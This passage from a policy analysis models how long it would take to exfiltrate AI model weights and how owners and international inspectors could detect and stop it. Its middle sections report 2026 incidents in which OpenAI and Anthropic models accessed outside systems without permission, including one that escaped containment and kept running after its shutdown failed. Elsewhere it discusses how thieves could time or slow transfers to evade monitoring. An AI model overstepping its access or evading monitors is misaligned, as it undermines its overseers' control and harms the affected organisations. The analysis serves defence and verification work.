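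A state that diverts its own model could copy the one-terabyte file to a drive in 17 minutes and run it within another hour. It would have done both before a foreign inspector had assessed the first alert, so other countries would need defences ready beforehand.

### Three transfers worked through

Suppose a thief starts copying the one-terabyte model on the day of its release and needs one day to get the finished copy running, which is within the earlier range of three hours to four days for a prepared thief. Open models match its hacking ability after 198 days. While the copying continues, the owner has the same chance p of noticing it each day. The chance that the owner has noticed after T days is then

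1 − (1 − p)^T.

If the owner has a 2% chance of noticing a loss each day, the chance of having noticed it is 25% after two weeks and 98% after 200 days. It takes 114 days to reach 90%.

| | One hour | Two weeks | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaving | 1,000 GB an hour | 71 GB a day | 5 GB a day |
| Stop deadline | 1 hour | Day 14 | Day 200 |
| Chance of noticing by then | 0.08% | 25% | 98% |
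| Use deadline | 25 hours | Day 15 | Day 201 |
| Advantage left when the copy runs | 197 days | 183 days | None |

The one-hour thief almost always succeeds. To catch the two-week thief 90% of the time, the owner would need a 15% chance of noticing the theft each day instead of 2%. The 200-day thief will probably fail, and even one who succeeds gets the model three days too late to have an advantage in hacking.

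The fixed 2% understates the fast thief's risk of discovery, since a large flow of data is easier to spot than a small one. If every 5 GB carried a 2% chance of discovery, the owner would have a 98% chance of noticing each of the three transfers before it finished. In the one-hour case, half of the alarms would come within about ten minutes. A slower transfer would then help the owner only by allowing more time to respond and letting the model age.

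The formula also assumes that the chance of noticing a theft stays the same each day, however long it has gone unnoticed. This is wrong if the monitoring has a blind spot. Suppose half of all thieves use a method that the owner has a 4% chance of noticing each day, and the other half use one that the owner cannot detect. The average chance on the first day is still 2%, but after 200 days the owner has noticed only about half of the thefts. Anyone who relies on a long transfer time should therefore put more effort into finding unmonitored ways to copy the model out than into watching the known ones more closely.

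### How long real intrusions go unnoticed

Security companies publish figures that can replace the assumed 2%. Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins, measures how long intruders are inside a network before anyone discovers them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage. Intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, which hides on network equipment that ordinary security software does not cover, went undetected for nearly 400 days.

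If the chance of discovery is the same every day, a median time to discovery of 14 days implies a daily chance of 4.8%, and a median of 122 days implies 0.57%.

| Daily chance of discovery | After 1 day | After 14 days | After 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (assumed above) | 2% | 25% | 98% |
| 4.8% (all intrusions) | 5% | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.57% (espionage) | 0.6% | 8% | 68% |

The parties to an agreement would worry most about theft by foreign intelligence services, so the espionage figure is the better guide. At that rate, nearly a third of 200-day leaks would finish unnoticed, and the owner would have to make the transfer take about 405 days to have a 90% chance of catching it. An egress limit based on the assumed 2% would be far too loose.

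Mandiant's figures leave out intrusions that nobody discovered, so the true delays are longer. But the figures measure delay from when the intruder enters the network, and a thief may need weeks to get from there to the weights. The owner could catch the thief in that time, before the copying starts.

IBM's annual survey found much longer delays. Organisations took a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The survey covered 602 organisations with incidents between March 2025 and February 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). A few very long cases raise a mean much more than a median, which may explain part of the difference from Mandiant. With IBM's averages, the owner would notice the 200-day leak 17 days before it finished and contain it 47 days after. An owner willing to take the whole service offline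 could stop it much sooner.

In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), 52% of organisations first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, 34% heard from an outsider and 14% heard from the attacker, often in a ransom demand. A thief who wants to use a model secretly will not alert its owner this way. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, while the BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted 393 days on average. If the owner of the one-terabyte model kept logs for only 90 days, the records of the first 110 days of a 200-day leak would be gone by the end, and the owner could not work out how much of the file had leaked.

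The best-known leaks of model weights were discovered quickly because someone published the weights. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed within days that a model posted anonymously was one of its own. These cases are a poor guide to how soon a company would notice a theft if the thief kept the copy private.

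### Delays at AI companies in 2026

In 2026, several AI companies had to work out when their own models had accessed outside systems without permission. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but they provide dated evidence of how long such companies take to notice something unexpected.

| Incident | Began | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems | 9 July | By Hugging Face, 11–13 July; by OpenAI, 19–20 July | 2–4 days; 10–11 days |
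| OpenAI model reaching an outside chatbot | 20 September | The same day | Up to 15 minutes |
| Three incidents in Anthropic's tests | April, for the earliest | 24 July | About 3 months |
| A fourth incident in Anthropic's tests | January | August | About 7 months |

Fortune (2026) dates the Hugging Face attack to 9–13 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests it detected the attack on 11 July. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests a slightly later date. Also on 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to the programmer Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI found the attack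 on its own systems on 19 July and realised a day later that the two incidents were the same.

Anthropic began searching its old test records on 23 July only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. The first search also missed a set of records. Staff found the gap in August while preparing material for an outside reviewer, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This is an example of the blind-spot problem, because no number of repeat searches of the original records would have revealed the January incident.

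Thefts could take longer to discover, because a thief would try to hide and the models in Anthropic's tests had little reason to. But companies probably guard their weights more closely than they guarded these test environments. Still, a delay of seven months is longer than even the slowest transfer in the worked cases.

### From the alarm to the halt

Detection is only the first term in the inequality. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff saw signs of unauthorised internet access as early as late May. A security alert followed on 27 June, but responders saw no need to halt the test. The Hugging Face attack began 12 days later. OpenAI later acknowledged that its response had been inadequate.

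TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an alert came within 15 minutes and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI has also described faster procedures. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they halt the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down, which should make failures like the one on 20 September less likely.

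The table applies these times to the one-hour transfer, assuming that the alert comes after 15 minutes and that data leaves at a steady 1,000 GB an hour.

| Response | Time until the halt | Share of the file gone |
|---|---|---|
| As on 20 September | About 2 hours 48 minutes | All of it, after one hour |
| Halt after 30 unresolved minutes | About 46 minutes | 76% |
| Halt as soon as someone acknowledges the alert | About 19 minutes | 31% |

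The company can therefore stop even a one-hour transfer if it decides quickly enough. The 35 seconds hardly matter, because detection and decision take up nearly all the time. Control Room covers only what models produce on OpenAI's research computers. It could cut off a leak through a model's answers, but stopping someone who copies the file to a drive would require a different alarm and a guard at the door.

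### Periodic visits and continuous monitoring

The IAEA's monthly visits would rarely catch a fast transfer in progress. If a thief starts at a random time, the chance that a monthly visit falls within the transfer is about 0.1% for a one-hour transfer and 47% for a two-week transfer. A thief who knows the schedule can reduce both chances to zero by starting right after a visit. Inspectors who did arrive in time would learn nothing from counting the files, and could usefully check only the equipment that had monitored the exits since their last visit.

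Arms control inspectors have watched exits continuously before. For 13 years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes this arrangement and presents data from Uppsala University on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In those data, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to check on each other.

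They conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup when something looks wrong. The timings above support this, but the treaty data supports it only weakly, because how often past treaties used a method is weak evidence of how well it worked. In the same data, bilateral treaties relied on inspectors from the two parties 95% of the time, so an agreement between the United States and China would probably start with its own parties' inspectors, the type that has used remote monitoring least. The proposed monitoring network would also collect information on power supplies, chip exports and cloud computing, which is useful for detecting large-scale training but would hardly reveal a copied file.

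Continuous monitoring risks exposing more secrets than occasional visits do. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that every additional assurance measure may expose valuable secrets. Records of when chips are busy could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

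Daley thinks this can become a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts the data it shares, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better analysis doesn't solve this, because software that finds violations can also find secrets.

Daley's example is an agreement on training runs, where inspectors may need to know a good deal about how a data centre works. They would need to know less to check a limit on outgoing data. A sealed meter could report each hour only whether traffic had stayed below the limit. This would reveal much less than a full record of chip use, or even the exact volume of traffic, which would show how busy the service was. If traffic had exceeded the limit, inspectors would want the detailed records just when the owner had the most reason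 to refuse. Daley recommends testing in advance what each monitoring system reveals beyond compliance, and letting the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. Daley concedes that whether this could work against a determined state is still conjecture.

### What an international body could do in time

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors can begin a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). In the one-hour case, they would arrive at least 11 hours after the file had gone. In the two-week case, they could arrive in time if the alarm came by day 13. But a state first has to request the inspection, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have not done so when the suspect had a powerful protector. The same researchers propose letting unusual computing activity trigger inspections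 automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

Stopping a state takes longer still. The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish it, and the chemical weapons inspectorate also depends largely on the UN Security Council and its member states for enforcement. Wasil describes how Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Council after Syria broke the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iran's secret nuclear programme came to light in the early 2000s, but the agreement to limit it took effect only in 2016. China, Russia and the United States all have vetoes, so the Council is unlikely to act against the countries with the most powerful models.

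The Iran agreement aimed to slow Iran enough to keep it about a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to negotiate if it broke the rules. The policy researcher Brundage warns in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the equivalent time for AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some important changes, though the most dangerous activities might take months. For model weights, the closest equivalent to slowing Iran is a strict limit on outgoing data, which leaves more time to respond by lengthening the transfer.

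The parties could also agree in advance that a broken seal or an excessive flow of data would cut the connection automatically, so nobody would have to call a meeting first. The international body could then warn all members within minutes and send inspectors the next day. This would work well against theft. But a government that wanted to divert its own model would look for a way to move it out that had no automatic switch, and the body could then do little except issue a warning.

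### What remains possible after the copy has gone

Discovering that a model has been stolen can still help defenders, though how much depends on what they can do before open models catch up. Daley writes that discovering a banned training run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", which is slightly too pessimistic for a stolen model.

| Action | Time it takes | What it achieves |
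|---|---|---|
| Change passwords and keys | Hours to days | Protects the remaining copies |
| Warn those at risk | 3 days after discovery at Anthropic | Lets them prepare |
| Look for flaws with the owner's copy | Days to weeks (judgement) | Shows what the thief could attack |
| Repair software | 96–119 days, then often months to install | Blocks particular attacks |
| Stop sales and rentals of chips | Days to months (judgement) | Limits how many copies can run |
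| Impose sanctions | Months to years, if at all | Deters the next theft |

Companies sometimes warn affected organisations quickly, but often they don't. Anthropic found its first three incidents on a Friday and, the following Monday, told the organisations it could reach. TechSpot reports that the Australian government didn't hear until September about an OpenAI agent that had bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics website in June. An agreement could set a deadline for warnings much more easily than for detection, because a company controls when it sends a warning. A public warning may push the thief to use the model sooner, so the owner might first tell software makers and other governments privately.

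The owner of a stolen model still has the model, unlike the owner of stolen plutonium. The owner can use its copy to find the software flaws that the thief's copy is likely to find, and report them to the companies that can fix them.

Repairs take much longer, because by the median times given earlier, software makers need 96 to 119 days to fix a reported flaw. If the thief got the model on the day of its release, the owner would have to notice within about 80 to 100 days for the fixes to be ready before open models matched it at hacking. If the owner noticed after 122 days, the median for espionage, the fixes would arrive 218 to 241 days after the theft, when anyone could download an equally good model. Installing the fixes would take more time, so defenders would have to start with the most important systems. Some attackers will exploit flaws before fixes exist anyway. Kutscher estimates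 that in 2025 exploitation began on average seven days before a fix was available.

Restricting chips would do little against a thief who needs only 16 of them and probably has them already, but it could matter if the thief wanted to run thousands of agents. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, countries would update their chip registers only every 90 days, so a thief inside a member country could use unregistered chips for most of three months before the next check.

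### False alarms and missed losses

The owner could notice more thefts by making the alarm more sensitive, but this would also produce more false alarms. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million test records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for review by an AI model. The model identified the same four serious incidents and no others, or one for every 2.3 million records reviewed. People could not have read all the flagged records, but cheap automated review makes it practical to flag this many.

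Continuous monitoring produces more false alarms because it repeats the test more often. A 5% chance of a false alarm is tolerable in an annual plutonium balance, but a 5% chance every day would produce about 18 false alarms a year at each data centre. To keep the annual chance at 5%, inspectors would have to lower the daily chance to about 0.014%.

A stricter alarm makes leaks harder to notice. Suppose a data centre's daily outgoing traffic varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of 35 GB, and a thief adds 70 GB a day to finish in about two weeks. On any one day, inspectors have a 64% chance of noticing with the looser alarm but only a 5% chance with the stricter one. Over the two weeks, the stricter alarm gives them about a 50% chance of noticing at least once.

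Neither alarm would be much use against a leak of 5 GB a day, which is small compared with the normal variation. Inspectors would need to add up the excess over a longer period. After 100 days, the leak would total 500 GB, while the random errors would typically come to about 350 GB if they were independent from day to day. A single check at that point, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would detect the leak about 41% of the time. Nuclear inspectors look for protracted diversion in much the same way.

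How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows each one. If C is the cost of acting on a false alarm and L is the loss that acting on a real one would prevent, it is worth acting when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

C ÷ (C + L).

Suppose inspectors watch 20 data centres, each with a false alarm every 100 days, and every two years a thief makes an attempt at one of them, which also sets off an alarm. The inspectors would see about 73 false alarms a year, and about one alarm in 147 would be real. If pausing traffic for an hour costs $1 million and a stolen model would cause $1 billion in damage, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real theft is above 0.1%. Here the chance is about 0.7%, so the inspectors should pause traffic after every alarm. These costs are invented, but the conclusion would be the same if a pause cost six times as much.

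If a false public accusation against another government could wreck the agreement and do as much harm as a theft, inspectors would need to think the alarm more likely real than not before making an accusation. An agreement should therefore set a low threshold for pausing the traffic, a higher one for sending inspectors and the highest for publicly naming a violator.

People also get used to false alarms. After 146 of them, a team might well ignore the real one, which is a good argument for OpenAI's rule that staff must halt a process unless they can clear the alert within 30 minutes. Between rival states, though, an automatic pause would let one side interrupt the other's work by setting off alarms on purpose. The parties would probably have to limit how long each pause could last and investigate repeated alarms jointly.

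The final choice of thresholds would be political. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Experts could estimate how often they would mistake an earthquake for an explosion, but each government decided how much doubt it could accept. The two governments failed to settle this and several other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.
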